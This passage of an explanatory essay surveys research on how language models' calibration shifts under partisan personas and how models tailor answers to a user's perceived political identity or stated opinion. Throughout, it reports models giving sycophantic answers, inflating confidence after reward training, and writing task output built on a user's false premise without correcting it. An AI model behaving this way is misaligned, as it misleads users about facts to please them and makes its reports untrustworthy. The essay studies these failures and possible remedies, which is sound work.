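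A model can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell true claims from false ones. In this example, 26 of the 100 claims are true, so a model that gave every claim a probability of 0.26 would have no calibration error. Researchers therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). Lower scores are better. The simulated partisan scores 0.23 against the truth, worse than the 0.19 of the model that always answers 0.26.

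### When the party's answer replaces the evidence

Suppose the evidence gives a claim a 10% chance of being true. Speakers from Marta's party affirm it 60% of the time and speakers from the other party 20%. From the start of a conversation, the model infers an 80% chance that the speaker belongs to Marta's party. By the mixture formula, the chance that this speaker will affirm the claim is

0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.52.

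If the question is what the speaker will say, 0.52 is the best possible answer. The trouble starts if the model gives the same number when someone asks whether the claim is true. If the claim has probability p of being true and the model answers q, its expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

If a claim has a 10% chance of being true, an answer of 0.10 has an expected Brier score of 0.09, the lowest and best possible. An answer of 0.52 adds 0.42², raising the expected score to about 0.27. Someone who knew nothing and answered 0.50 would have an expected score of 0.25.

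A model could avoid this mistake by keeping separate estimates of what the speaker believes and what is true. Some evidence suggests that models largely do this. *Belief-Sim* (2026) measured how confident three models were that certain false claims were false, then had them simulate people judging those claims. A model's simulated people rejected a claim slightly more often when the model was more confident that it was false, with correlations of only about 0.08 to 0.12. So a model's own estimate has little influence on its portrayals. The 0.52 error would require influence in the other direction, from the portrayal to the estimate, which these correlations don't measure.

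### Why averaging over the parties doesn't help

Giving both parties equal weight to remove the slant produces an answer of 0.40 in the example and a Brier score of 0.18, still twice the minimum. No other weighting gives the correct answer of 0.10, because every weighted average of 0.60 and 0.20 lies between them. If one party affirmed the claim less than 10% of the time, some weighting would give the correct answer, but we would already need to know the truth to choose it.

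Averaging across roles can also hide calibration errors. Suppose a model portrays the president's supporters and assigns a 70% probability to each of 100 claims of good economic news, of which 50 are true. It then portrays opponents who demand stronger evidence before they concede anything to the president, and assigns 70% to each of another 100 such claims, of which 90 are true. In a combined reliability table, 140 of the 200 claims are true, so the model looks perfectly calibrated at 70%. Separate tables would show that it is 20 points too confident when portraying supporters and 20 points too cautious when portraying opponents.

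Errors can cancel in a single persona's average too, if it assigns too much probability to claims that flatter its party and too little to claims that embarrass that party. Researchers therefore need a separate calibration curve for each combination of persona and slant of claim. If the model adjusts its answers to the politics it infers from the conversation, they also need to separate the curves by the user's politics.

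### How well models predict what groups say

The invented partisan was perfectly calibrated about its own party, but real models are not. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) found that the average answers of two models' simulated respondents differed from those of real people by about half a standard deviation, even when the answers fitted the persona well. For example, 33% of real respondents called themselves "quite interested" in politics, compared with 80% of Gemini's simulated respondents and 89% of GPT-5-mini's.

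*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) scored 45 models on predicting how groups of people answered questions from 20 datasets. A score of 100 meant a perfect match, and 0 meant no better than treating every answer as equally likely. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Scores rose with model size, so today's models may well do better. Models had the most trouble with groups defined by religion or ideology, which matter most here.

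How researchers prompt a model also makes a large difference to its predictions. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, compared two ways of predicting Pew opinion survey results with GPT-4o. When they had it answer as 100 individual people and pooled the answers, 46% of the answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. When they asked it for the whole population's distribution, the figure was 22%. The individual portrayals failed partly because they barely varied. In 57% of the repeated cases, the same persona gave the same answer to the same question all 50 times. Treating that consistency as confidence would give a figure of 100%, even if the model, when asked for the group's distribution, would put that answer at only 60%.

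Researchers can correct such errors afterward. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) reports that adjusting models' predicted opinion distributions brought them closer to human ones in about 95% of the settings tested. Survey researchers also call this adjustment "calibration", but it matches the model's answers to what the group says, whether or not the group is right.

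### Confidence under personas and with different users

A persona can change how confident a model sounds even when its accuracy barely changes. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025), Xu, Wen and colleagues had three models from 2024 answer science questions as an expert, a layperson or a randomly chosen person. In a separate prompt, they asked how many of ten questions the persona would get right. The models gave high estimates for experts and low ones for laypeople, though they answered about equally well in every role. Two of the models also gave lower estimates when they played women, again with little change in accuracy.

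These models seem to have learned how confident different kinds of people are supposed to be. Wu and colleagues found that models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable chose "I don't know" more often, which is consistent with this. Xu and colleagues didn't test party personas, but a partisan persona could plausibly harm calibration by changing which claims the model affirms, as in the 0.52 example, and by adding the certainty that people associate with committed partisans.

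Kozlowski and colleagues used party personas, and their truth probe gave the same disputed claims very different probabilities depending on the persona. They didn't record which claims were true, so we can't calculate a Brier score or tell whether the shift made the probabilities better or worse. The probe also doesn't measure the confidence a user would see.

*Who's Asking?* (2025) added descriptions of the user to factual questions and found that descriptions unrelated to the question usually lowered accuracy. On one set of short factual questions, Llama 4 fell from 22.2% correct to 19.7%. If the model's confidence stayed the same, its calibration got worse, but the test measured only accuracy.

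*BASIL* (2025) compares the probability a model gives a claim when a third party believes it with the probability it gives when the user does. If the first is 0.10 and the second is 0.15, the score is (0.15 − 0.10)/0.10, an increase of 50%. The third party serves as a baseline because another person's belief can be real evidence, and a model that raises its estimate equally in both cases may just be treating that belief as evidence.

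*Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) tests a way to correct a model's confidence using what the user suggested and how sure the user sounded. The correction worked when users' confidence was well calibrated, but the results were less conclusive when it wasn't. It would therefore probably help least with users who confidently state a false partisan claim.

### When political evidence is vague or missing

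Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested whether models' answers acknowledge when political evidence is inconclusive. They prompted GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash with questions about where German and Dutch parties stood on issues in the 2025 national elections, each accompanied by a passage. Some passages stated the party's position clearly. In other versions, they removed the position, made it vague, or added a passage that contradicted it. A panel of three smaller models then checked each answer for accuracy, neutrality and appropriate certainty.

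In the German test, the models passed 97% of the checks when the evidence was clear, 86% when it was missing, 85% when it was vague and 80% when it was contradictory. Confidence was a particular problem with vague evidence, where only 61% of the answers told the user about the evidence's limits. When the passage was missing, GPT declined to answer, but Claude and Qwen often noted the gap and then answered from memory.

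Those answers from memory matched the party's real position 93% of the time for Claude and 79% for Qwen. Peters and colleagues count them as failures because the models went beyond the evidence they were given, which is a reasonable rule for a voting guide. But answers that are right 93% of the time can be well calibrated if the model expresses about 93% confidence in them. The benchmark measures whether a model's wording fits the passage it was given, not whether its confidence matches its accuracy.

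Peters and colleagues suspect that the models' prior expectations about each party explain part of the pattern. With newer parties, such as Germany's BSW, the models tended to merge contradictory passages into one position instead of pointing out the conflict. When the researchers replaced party names with neutral labels in the vague condition, most parties' scores improved slightly, but BSW's fell for two of the models. These changes are hard to explain without some influence from the party's name. However, the researchers inferred the expectations from the models' answers and didn't measure them directly. For example, GPT and Qwen often favored the first of two contradictory German passages, which could reflect an expectation about the party or a tendency to favor whichever passage comes first.

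These questions asked about parties' positions, so they test a model's knowledge of groups more than its knowledge of the world. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) found that a GPT model tended to reject false claims about the far-right German party AfD more than those about other parties, even on topics where the model knew little. This is slightly closer to evidence of learned suspicion of a group. On those topics, the model may have relied on the party's name rather than knowledge of the claim. A model that does this would look well informed on a test containing only false claims, but it would wrongly reject true ones.

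### Overconfidence that has nothing to do with party

Models are also overconfident on nonpolitical questions. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested people and five models on newly generated yes-or-no reasoning questions. People expected to get 70% right and got 66%, so they were overconfident by about 4 points. The models, all released by 2024, were overconfident by 20 to 60 points, although the better ones were about as accurate as people.

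The accuracy of people and GPT-4o differed most when they were unsure. People who were completely certain were right 81% of the time, much like GPT-4o when it was certain. But for every 10-point drop in confidence, accuracy fell by about 5 points for people and about 25 for GPT-4o. People also chose "50:50" for almost 35% of their answers.

If models had simply copied the overconfidence of people like these, the error should have been closer to 4 points. People may sound more confident in writing than they are, since few post to say they don't know something. But there is good evidence that post-training causes much of the problem.

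*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with their finished versions on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The finished versions answered about 5% more questions correctly, but their calibration error was higher by an average of about 16 points. The increase ranged from 5 points in Llama 3.1 70B to 36 in the smallest Gemma model. Most of the increase came from the additional training, and the rest came from the chat format.

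Xie, Liu and Yao explain in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) why rewards could have this effect. Suppose answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A model trained to predict the correct answers learns to give A a probability of 0.60. A model trained to earn a point for each correct answer does best by always choosing A, so training pushes A's probability toward 1. The way tests are scored can add to this pressure. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth making.

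Xie and colleagues' experiment supports part of this account. They trained copies of one small model on the same material in three ways. Calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.034 after training on correct answers, to 0.135 after reinforcement learning, and to 0.117 after training on preferred and rejected answers. They describe the last two methods as harmful to calibration, but on this measure both improved it slightly. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment is better evidence that training on correct answers repairs calibration than that reinforcement learning damages it. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) gives more direct evidence of damage. It found that models became more overconfident during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

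Rewarding agreement has had a less obvious effect on calibration so far. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for agreeing with planted wrong answers. Its calibration error on ordinary questions rose from 0.097 to 0.103, which could easily be chance. The model had often corrected the wrong answers before training, so the reward may have been too weak. The test questions also contained no user opinion to agree with, and we would expect the damage to appear on questions that do.

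The fix that Xie and colleagues recommend improved calibration about the world because their training text consisted of correct answers. If the training text were partisan posts instead, more of the same training would make the model better at predicting what Marta's friends would say, but not at predicting unemployment.

### Telling the causes apart

Copying a party's rate of agreement should produce different errors from training that rewards confidence. Suppose the evidence gives one claim a 10% chance of being true and another a 90% chance, and Marta's party affirms each 60% of the time. A model that copies the party's rate will give both claims a probability of 60%, which is too high for the first and too low for the second. Training that rewards confidence would push the model's answers toward 0% and 100%. Switching the persona to the other party should change the errors caused by copying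 but have little effect on those caused by the training.

Errors caused by thin evidence should shrink when the model receives better evidence, such as the latest official unemployment figures. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) tested left-leaning and right-leaning fact-checking chatbots and found that their accuracy depended partly on which websites each could use. A right-leaning chatbot that gets a fact wrong may therefore have read a poor source rather than learned the error from conservatives' posts.

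How researchers ask for confidence can also affect the result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. A simulated partisan that has just written "unemployment is rising" may report high confidence simply because it wrote the sentence. To avoid this, researchers could ask for the probability in a fresh conversation, before the persona has made any claims.

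The model's activations could provide a further check. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a pattern in the activations that tracked how often a model got a question right (r = 0.80), although the model's stated confidence did not. If a model's stated confidence rose when it took on a party persona but this pattern stayed the same, the persona would have changed only how sure the model sounds, not its internal estimate of whether it is right. If both changed, the persona would have affected the internal estimate too.

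## Sycophancy toward a user's perceived identity

Chatbot users don't ordinarily ask the model to play a partisan, but they may be partisans themselves. Suppose Marta mentions that she votes against the president's party and then asks whether unemployment is rising. To adjust its answer to her political identity, the model has to detect the cue, infer which group she belongs to, predict what that group would say, and shift its answer toward that prediction.

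A simple formula separates the last step from the others:

answer = a + λ(v − a),

where a is the probability the model would give a neutral user, v is the view it predicts for this user, and λ is the share of the distance that it moves. In the example from the previous section, the evidence gave the claim a 10% chance of being true, and the model predicted that a speaker like Marta would affirm it 52% of the time. With λ = 0, the model tells her 10%. With λ = 0.5, it tells her 31%, and with λ = 1 it repeats her party's answer back to her.

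A model that can estimate v has learned something true about people. It is sycophantic only if λ is above zero. An unchanged answer may mean that the model detected the identity cue but didn't adjust to it, or that it didn't detect the cue at all, so a good experiment tests for cue detection as well as changes in the answer.

Early research on sycophancy looked at users who made their views obvious. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) credits Ethan Perez and colleagues (2022) with finding that models repeatedly give the answer a user prefers, and with evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback can make this worse. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that models often abandoned correct answers to factual questions when a user asked something like "Are you sure?", according to *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*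 (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026).

### From a cue to a predicted view

Some identity cues affect models' answers much more than others. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues invented 2,700 users by combining political ideologies, races, genders, ages and education levels, and put each user's biography before questions from national election surveys. In all eight models they analyzed, answers moved left for self-described liberals and right for self-described conservatives. The gap between the two ranged from 0.61 points on a five-point scale for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Race, gender, age and education had small and inconsistent effects, although they correlate with how people vote. Either the models inferred little from these weaker cues, or what they inferred didn't affect their answers.

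A user's vocabulary can also reveal their politics. In another part of the study, paired prompts asked the same policy question in different terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and in 4.2% for closed ones. The terms also describe the subject differently, so these reversals may not be identity sycophancy.

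Jain and colleagues studied real conversations, where the clues to a user's identity are messier. They had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, for an average of 90 queries each. They gave each student's conversation history to two models and asked for explanations of political topics. The students judged that GPT-4.1 Mini had inferred their political views at least somewhat accurately in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45%. Explanations reflected the students' own views more closely only when the model had inferred those views correctly, and then by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. This is what the four steps predict, since a model can't move toward a view it hasn't inferred. But students whose politics were easy to infer may have stated their opinions outright during those two weeks, so the result could also reflect opinion sycophancy.

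In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested the prediction directly by giving six models 500 Pew survey questions on which the parties differ most. With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the questions. That share rose to 85% to 93% when the question began "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view", and fell to 14% to 43% when the person asking was introduced as a conservative Republican. On 30 of the most partisan questions, the researchers also asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. The models chose the Democratic answer 87% of the time for the progressive and 19% for the conservative. The models could therefore predict each side's view, and their own answers shifted toward it.

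With no introduction, the models still gave the Democratic answer as the one the asker wanted 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel infer that the left lean of many models is partly accommodation to an imagined asker, probably an academic. One of their checks suggests that this effect is small. When the asker was a retiree filling in a mailed survey, the answers moved right by only 0.03 on their measure of distance from Democrats' answers, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. Models may also assume that an unknown asker agrees with them.

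Törnberg and Schimmel also consider whether the models read "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to write conservative answers. They argue against this partly because the models that started furthest left moved furthest right (r = 0.80). But instruction-following would produce the same pattern if it brought every model to the same conservative position, since the models that started further left would have further to move. The phrase is ambiguous, so some of the shift may be persona conditioning, in which the model answers as if it were the user.

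### Separating who the user is from what they say

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) avoided that ambiguity in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* by describing the user in a separate block of the prompt. They also varied identity and opinion independently. They started with 450 policy dilemmas on the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy. For each one, a model wrote a short news item with evidence for both sides. In one news item, stricter air quality standards had led to 22% more new investment projects in renewable energy and a 12% rise in manufacturers' compliance costs.

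Thirteen models then wrote up to 200 words of commentary on each item under four conditions:

- The baseline prompt contained only the news item.
- The identity prompt added a description of the user as a member of one of nine groups from a 2021 Pew typology, which runs from the Progressive Left to Faith and Flag Conservatives.
- The opinion prompt added a first-person argument for one side, without anything that revealed the user's identity.
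- The combined prompt included both.

Three models scored every response from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). Two of them were among the 13 models being tested. Fu and colleagues measured how far each condition moved the score from the baseline.

All 13 models moved toward the side they associated with the identity, although the user had expressed no opinion. The size of the shift varied widely between models. Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-4.7 moved by as much as 9 points to the right and 7 to the left, while the full range across identities was only 4.0 points for Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and 4.6 for Llama-3.3-70B.

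Models that shifted less in response to identity labels often shifted more in response to stated opinions. Fu and colleagues measured how far apart right-leaning and left-leaning cues moved each model's answers. For Llama-3.3-70B, the difference was 4.6 points for identities and 10.3 for opinions. For Kimi-K2.5, it was 15.8 for identities and −5.2 for opinions, meaning Kimi leaned left when the user argued for the right, and vice versa. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between the two kinds of susceptibility was −0.76. A benchmark that tested only stated opinions would therefore have rated Kimi as one of the most independent models, even though it was among the most responsive to identity labels.

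Part of this negative correlation may come from the layout of the prompts. The identity appeared in the system prompt and the opinion in the user's message, so a model that gives system prompts extra weight would seem more susceptible to identity. When Fu and colleagues swapped the positions for Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, both cues still had significant effects, so position doesn't fully explain those effects. But a test of two models can't show whether the correlation across all 13 would hold after the swap.

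When a user supplied both cues, the combined shift was usually close to the larger of the two separate shifts rather than their sum. The combined shift averaged between 3.8 and 7.1 points, depending on the model, whereas the separate shifts summed to between 6.6 and 10.5.

The most revealing cases are those in which the user's label and stated opinion conflicted. When a user labeled a Committed Conservative argued for the left-leaning side, Kimi-K2.5 moved 6.9 points to the right and GPT-OSS-120B moved 6.8. Sycophancy toward the stated opinion would have moved them left, but both moved toward the views typical of the user's group. GPT-OSS-120B is the better example, because Kimi-K2.5 tends to argue against stated opinions anyway, and a left-leaning argument might have pushed it right without any label. Fu and colleagues also warn that their judges agreed less about responses to the prompt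 that combined label and opinion, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Stronger labels didn't always have stronger effects. Six of the 13 models shifted less for Faith and Flag Conservatives, the group furthest to the right, than for Committed Conservatives. In these cases, the models tended to describe the group instead of adopting its outlook. Perhaps they treated the description more as a topic to analyze than as information about the reader.

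Readers may find the effect of identity harder to spot than the effect of an opinion. The judges also marked whether each response showed particular kinds of bias, two of which changed as follows.

| | Neither cue | Identity only | Opinion only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats one position as the only defensible one | 18% | 30% | 38% | 49% |
| Leaves out one side's facts or arguments | 9% | 20% | 28% | 39% |

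An identity label raised both rates by a little over half as much as a stated opinion did. Someone who has argued for a position might suspect the model of going along with it. Marta mentioned only how she votes, so she would have less reason to, and the answer would often look balanced.

Several features of the experiment limit what it implies about Marta's question. The dilemmas concern policy, so no answer was false. The prompt's instructions were to give an opinion while "providing an analysis for a user" with a certain background, which a reasonable writer might take as a request to address that user's concerns. The group descriptions included their politics, so the models didn't have to infer much. Models also scored the responses, and on a sample of 100 responses to the combined prompt, their ratings correlated only moderately with people's (r = 0.63).

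### Does identity change the facts?

To see whether a model would give Marta a different unemployment rate, researchers need questions whose answers don't depend on the user. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) come close to this in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, with 132 yes-or-no questions they wrote on politically charged topics, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and intense. They put each question at the end of 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people whose demographic details were known. The question never changed, so any systematic difference in answers between groups had to come from the preceding conversation.

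Kearney and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. Both models gave more conservative answers to older users, and more liberal answers to women than to men and to Hispanic users than to white users. The average shifts seem to have been small. For gender and ethnicity, the plotted effects amount to at most a few percentage points on an evenly balanced question.

These differences don't always match how the groups vote. Both models gave more conservative answers to Black users than to white ones, although Black Americans vote overwhelmingly for Democrats. Most of the Black participants were from Africa, so the models may not have associated them with American voters. Alternatively, some feature of the conversations, such as their topics, may have changed the answers directly, without the models predicting anyone's politics.

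The conversations could also have contained opinions, since participants in two of the three types had been asked to talk about their values or something controversial. Kearney and colleagues controlled for the type of conversation but not for what each person said in it. The study is therefore good evidence that a user's earlier messages can shift answers to politicized factual questions, but weaker evidence that perceived identity causes the shift. Some of the questions are also less clear-cut than the unemployment rate, such as whether school vouchers improve student performance, and the study measured whether answers were consistent across users, not whether they were correct.

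When an answer does change with the user, the model may still represent the correct one internally. *Who's Asking?* found that irrelevant descriptions of a user lower accuracy on factual questions. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) then probed the activations of Llama 3.3 70B on a test of common misconceptions. The probes recovered factual knowledge about equally well whatever the user's race or gender, even where the answers differed. In terms of the formula, the neutral estimate a seems to stay the same while λ changes the answer the user gets. The test did not vary party, which predicts political claims far better than race or gender and might have a different effect.

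A user's perceived party can also affect which sources a model cites. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) examined AI agents that search for sources and keep a memory of the user. When the memory identified the user as a Republican, the first three sources cited shifted to the right, by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. The effect was largest for GPT-6.1 Sol. When the memory identified the user as a Democrat, the shift to the left was smaller and not statistically significant compared with having no memory, possibly because the sources already leaned left. If sources on each side report different facts about the economy, two users could come away with different beliefs even when all the citations are accurate.

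For stated opinions, the evidence on facts is much more extensive. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, wrote prompts about 349 factual propositions in which the user sounded anything from skeptical to convinced, without offering any new evidence. Judges estimated what probability each prompt and each response implied. For every proposition, they then fitted

logit(c) = α + β logit(v),

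where v is the probability the user seems to assign to the proposition, c is the probability the response conveys, and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The slope β plays the role of λ, and they report it multiplied by 100. A score of 20 means that the model moves about a fifth as far as the user.

Among the flagship models of August 2026, scores in conversation ranged from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. Claude Fable 5's score shows that opinion sycophancy on facts is not inevitable, at least when someone asks a question. If GLM-5.2 gave a false claim a 10% chance when the user sounded undecided, then with a slope of 0.28 it would convey about 17% to a user who sounded 90% sure.

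Every model did worse when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted. Claude Fable 5 rose to 19, and the flagship models ranged from 17 to 70. At a slope of 0.70, the 10% in the example would become 34%. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks in which the truth clearly mattered to the user. For example, a manager who wrongly believed that unemployment was rising might ask for a hiring plan based on that belief, and the business could lose applicants as a result. A model that would have corrected the manager in conversation may write the plan without comment.

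### When nobody but a grader will see the answer

Sharma and colleagues found that both people and the models trained to predict their preferences rate a response more highly when it agrees with the user. This suggested that sycophantic models seek approval, much as Marta might when she posts to her forum. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) proposes instead that models treat everything in the conversation as evidence and give too much weight to a user's unsupported assertions.

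Shapira and colleagues tested whether models shift more toward a user's answer when the user will see their response. They took difficult multiple-choice questions on nonpolitical subjects that a model had answered correctly and added a user's claim that a particular wrong option was right. In one condition, they told the model that the user would see its answer and might respond. In the other, they told it that only an independent grader would see the answer and the user would never find out. Four frontier models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, moved toward the user's wrong answer by similar amounts in both conditions. A separate check confirmed that the models could identify who would see the answer and act on that information when it mattered.

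This is the closest any experiment on models comes to changing a survey respondent's audience. Someone making the claim for show would drop it in private, but the models kept making it, which counts against the idea that their answers depended on the user's likely reaction.

Other results also fit the evidence account better. The models followed the same false claim more often when it came from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool than when it came from the user. They also followed a source more often when they were told it had been more accurate in the past. When the user and a reliable-sounding source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's, which is hard to explain as an attempt to win the user's approval. The user had somewhat more influence than a neutral third party making an equally unsupported claim, so there may be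 a small effect specific to users.

The private-grader test is limited, however, because Shapira and colleagues told the model in both conditions that its score depended only on being correct. This resembles paying both groups of survey respondents for accuracy and varying who hears the answer. Any approval-seeking that this instruction suppresses would be missing from both conditions, so comparing them would not reveal it.

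The test also can't rule out that approval originally caused the agreement. Training could have rewarded agreement so often that the model now agrees regardless of who is watching, much like the people in Funkhouser's account who have come to believe their own signals.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for such rewards in three collections of human preferences. Raters preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. This preference was often strongest when the user was right, so raters were partly rewarding accuracy. A model could still learn from it to agree with users in general. But preference training can't be the only source of the habit, because Yang and colleagues also found it in base models.

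Shapira and colleagues tested whether giving in to users and accepting corrections from reliable sources depend on the same parameters. In two small open-weight models, they identified the 1,000 parameters, out of billions, that contributed most to giving in to users, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic, even on new kinds of questions, and their general abilities barely changed. They also became less willing to accept corrections from experts, textbooks and tools, although the researchers had not used such examples to choose the parameters. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the chosen parameters were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with different examples. The two behaviors therefore seem to rely on partly overlapping mechanisms.

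It is unclear how much of this applies to identity. When Marta says that unemployment is rising, her statement is weak evidence, and a model can give it too much weight. Her party membership is hardly evidence about unemployment, so to make the same mistake, the model would have to predict what she thinks and then treat its prediction as something she had said. Also, if one tendency to over-weight the user's input caused both kinds of sycophancy, the models most susceptible to opinions should also have been susceptible to identities, but Fu and colleagues found the reverse.

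A version of the private-grader test with party labels would address this directly. Researchers would use checkable claims that one party's supporters often get wrong, and the user would mention a party but say nothing about the claim. Half of the answers would go to the user and half to a private grader. The researchers would also ask the model what the user probably believes, to confirm that it had inferred a view from the party label. If the label changed only the answers that the user could see, the model would be adjusting its answers to who would see them. If the label changed both sets of answers equally, the researchers could add to the prompt that the user hasn't formed a view on the claim. A model that had been treating the user's predicted view as evidence should then return to the answer it gives without a party label, while one that simply associates the label with the claim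 probably would not.

### When adapting to a user is legitimate

A good assistant takes some facts about its users into account. If Marta says that her applicants keep arriving with two other offers, that is evidence about the local job market, and the model should use it. If she asks which party's jobs plan would suit her, the answer should depend on what she values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore count agreement as a failure only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. Under their scheme, it is not sycophancy to agree with a valid claim, respect a real preference or acknowledge someone's experience.

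A user's identity can also shape how a model presents information. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) gives an example in which a model describes the healthcare debate. When the model knew nothing about the user, it listed points of contention such as drug prices and Medicaid expansion. When the user said "I am a Republican", it began with Republican priorities such as lower costs and more consumer choice. The second answer might be more useful to someone who wants to know what their own party is proposing, and it need not contain anything false.

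A reasonable standard for factual questions is that a model should give two users who supply the same evidence the same estimate, with the same confidence, whatever their parties. The model can choose different examples for each user, or explain to one why the official unemployment figures are more reliable than that user has heard, but it shouldn't tell one that unemployment is falling and the other that it may be rising.

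This standard is hardest to apply when a model decides which facts to mention. A Republican might trust a correction more if it comes from a conservative newspaper, so citing one could help the user reach the truth. But it could also spare the user from reading anything unwelcome. One way to tell these apart is to compare the sources the model cites to users from different parties. If the sources all report the same unemployment rate, the model has adapted only its choice of source, but if each user's sources support what that user's party already says, it has adapted the content too.

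Personalization makes these questions more pressing because the model may carry information about a user into conversations where it isn't relevant. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT statements typical of Democratic or Republican voters through its memory and custom instructions, then asked it about unrelated topics. ChatGPT's answers still varied with the politics it appeared to infer.

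Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages that invited agreement on subjects ranging from factual claims to users' opinions of their own work. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, so the models weren't just reacting to the presence of personal details. They agreed more when the profile fitted what the user was saying.

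### What the remedies achieve

The simplest remedy is an instruction. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) tested eight system prompts on two older models, using questions from Perez and colleagues' test. One of the prompts explicitly warned against sycophancy. Even with the most effective prompt, GPT-4o Mini gave the sycophantic answer 89% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 77%.

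Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned models on examples that matched the tone to the task, with firm replies when a user pressed for agreement. This raised the share of nonsycophantic answers from 3.7% to 9.6% in Llama 3.1 8B, their best fine-tuning result but still below what the best prompt achieved with that model. These models are far behind current ones. The scores Botas and colleagues report for Claude Fable 5 show that developers can now build models that do much better in conversation, but they don't show which part of Claude Fable 5's training was responsible.

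Giving a model a political persona also does little to reduce sycophancy. Fu and colleagues assigned five models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona. The persona changed a model's initial position, but explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far a user's identity or opinion then shifted it.

Lower sycophancy can also have a downside. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted answers suggested by a user and by a credible source. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had first got wrong.

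| | Adopts the user's answer | Adopts a credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much better in the first column, but it also rejected most suggestions from credible sources, including many that would have corrected its mistakes. It seems to be less sycophantic largely because it is less likely to change its answer, whoever makes the suggestion. Instructions against sycophancy had a similar effect within each model. Although they mentioned only users, they also made the models less responsive to reliable sources, and the drops in sycophancy and responsiveness were closely correlated (r = 0.87). Any test of a remedy should therefore include cases in which the model ought to change its answer.

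This trade-off should be less severe for identity sycophancy. A model that learns to ignore users' claims will miss some good corrections, but it could ignore a user's party on factual questions and lose very little, since party is almost no evidence about something like the unemployment rate. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* proposes a method that removes irrelevant details about the user, generates the factual content without them, and lets the user's identity influence only the presentation.

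For Marta, such a system would remove the sentence about how she votes but keep the one about her applicants' other offers. Deciding what to remove is harder when the cue is part of the question. If she asks whether unemployment is rising "under this disastrous president", the system can remove "disastrous" but must still make clear which president she means. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly suggest withholding stored profiles when a task calls for factual correction, but they didn't test this. They did find that putting about 32,000 tokens of unrelated technical discussion between a profile and the user's message reduced the profile's effect from 7 percentage points to 3.9. Adding that much text is impractical, but the result suggests that developers could reduce the effect without retraining the model, by changing when and where it receives information about the user.
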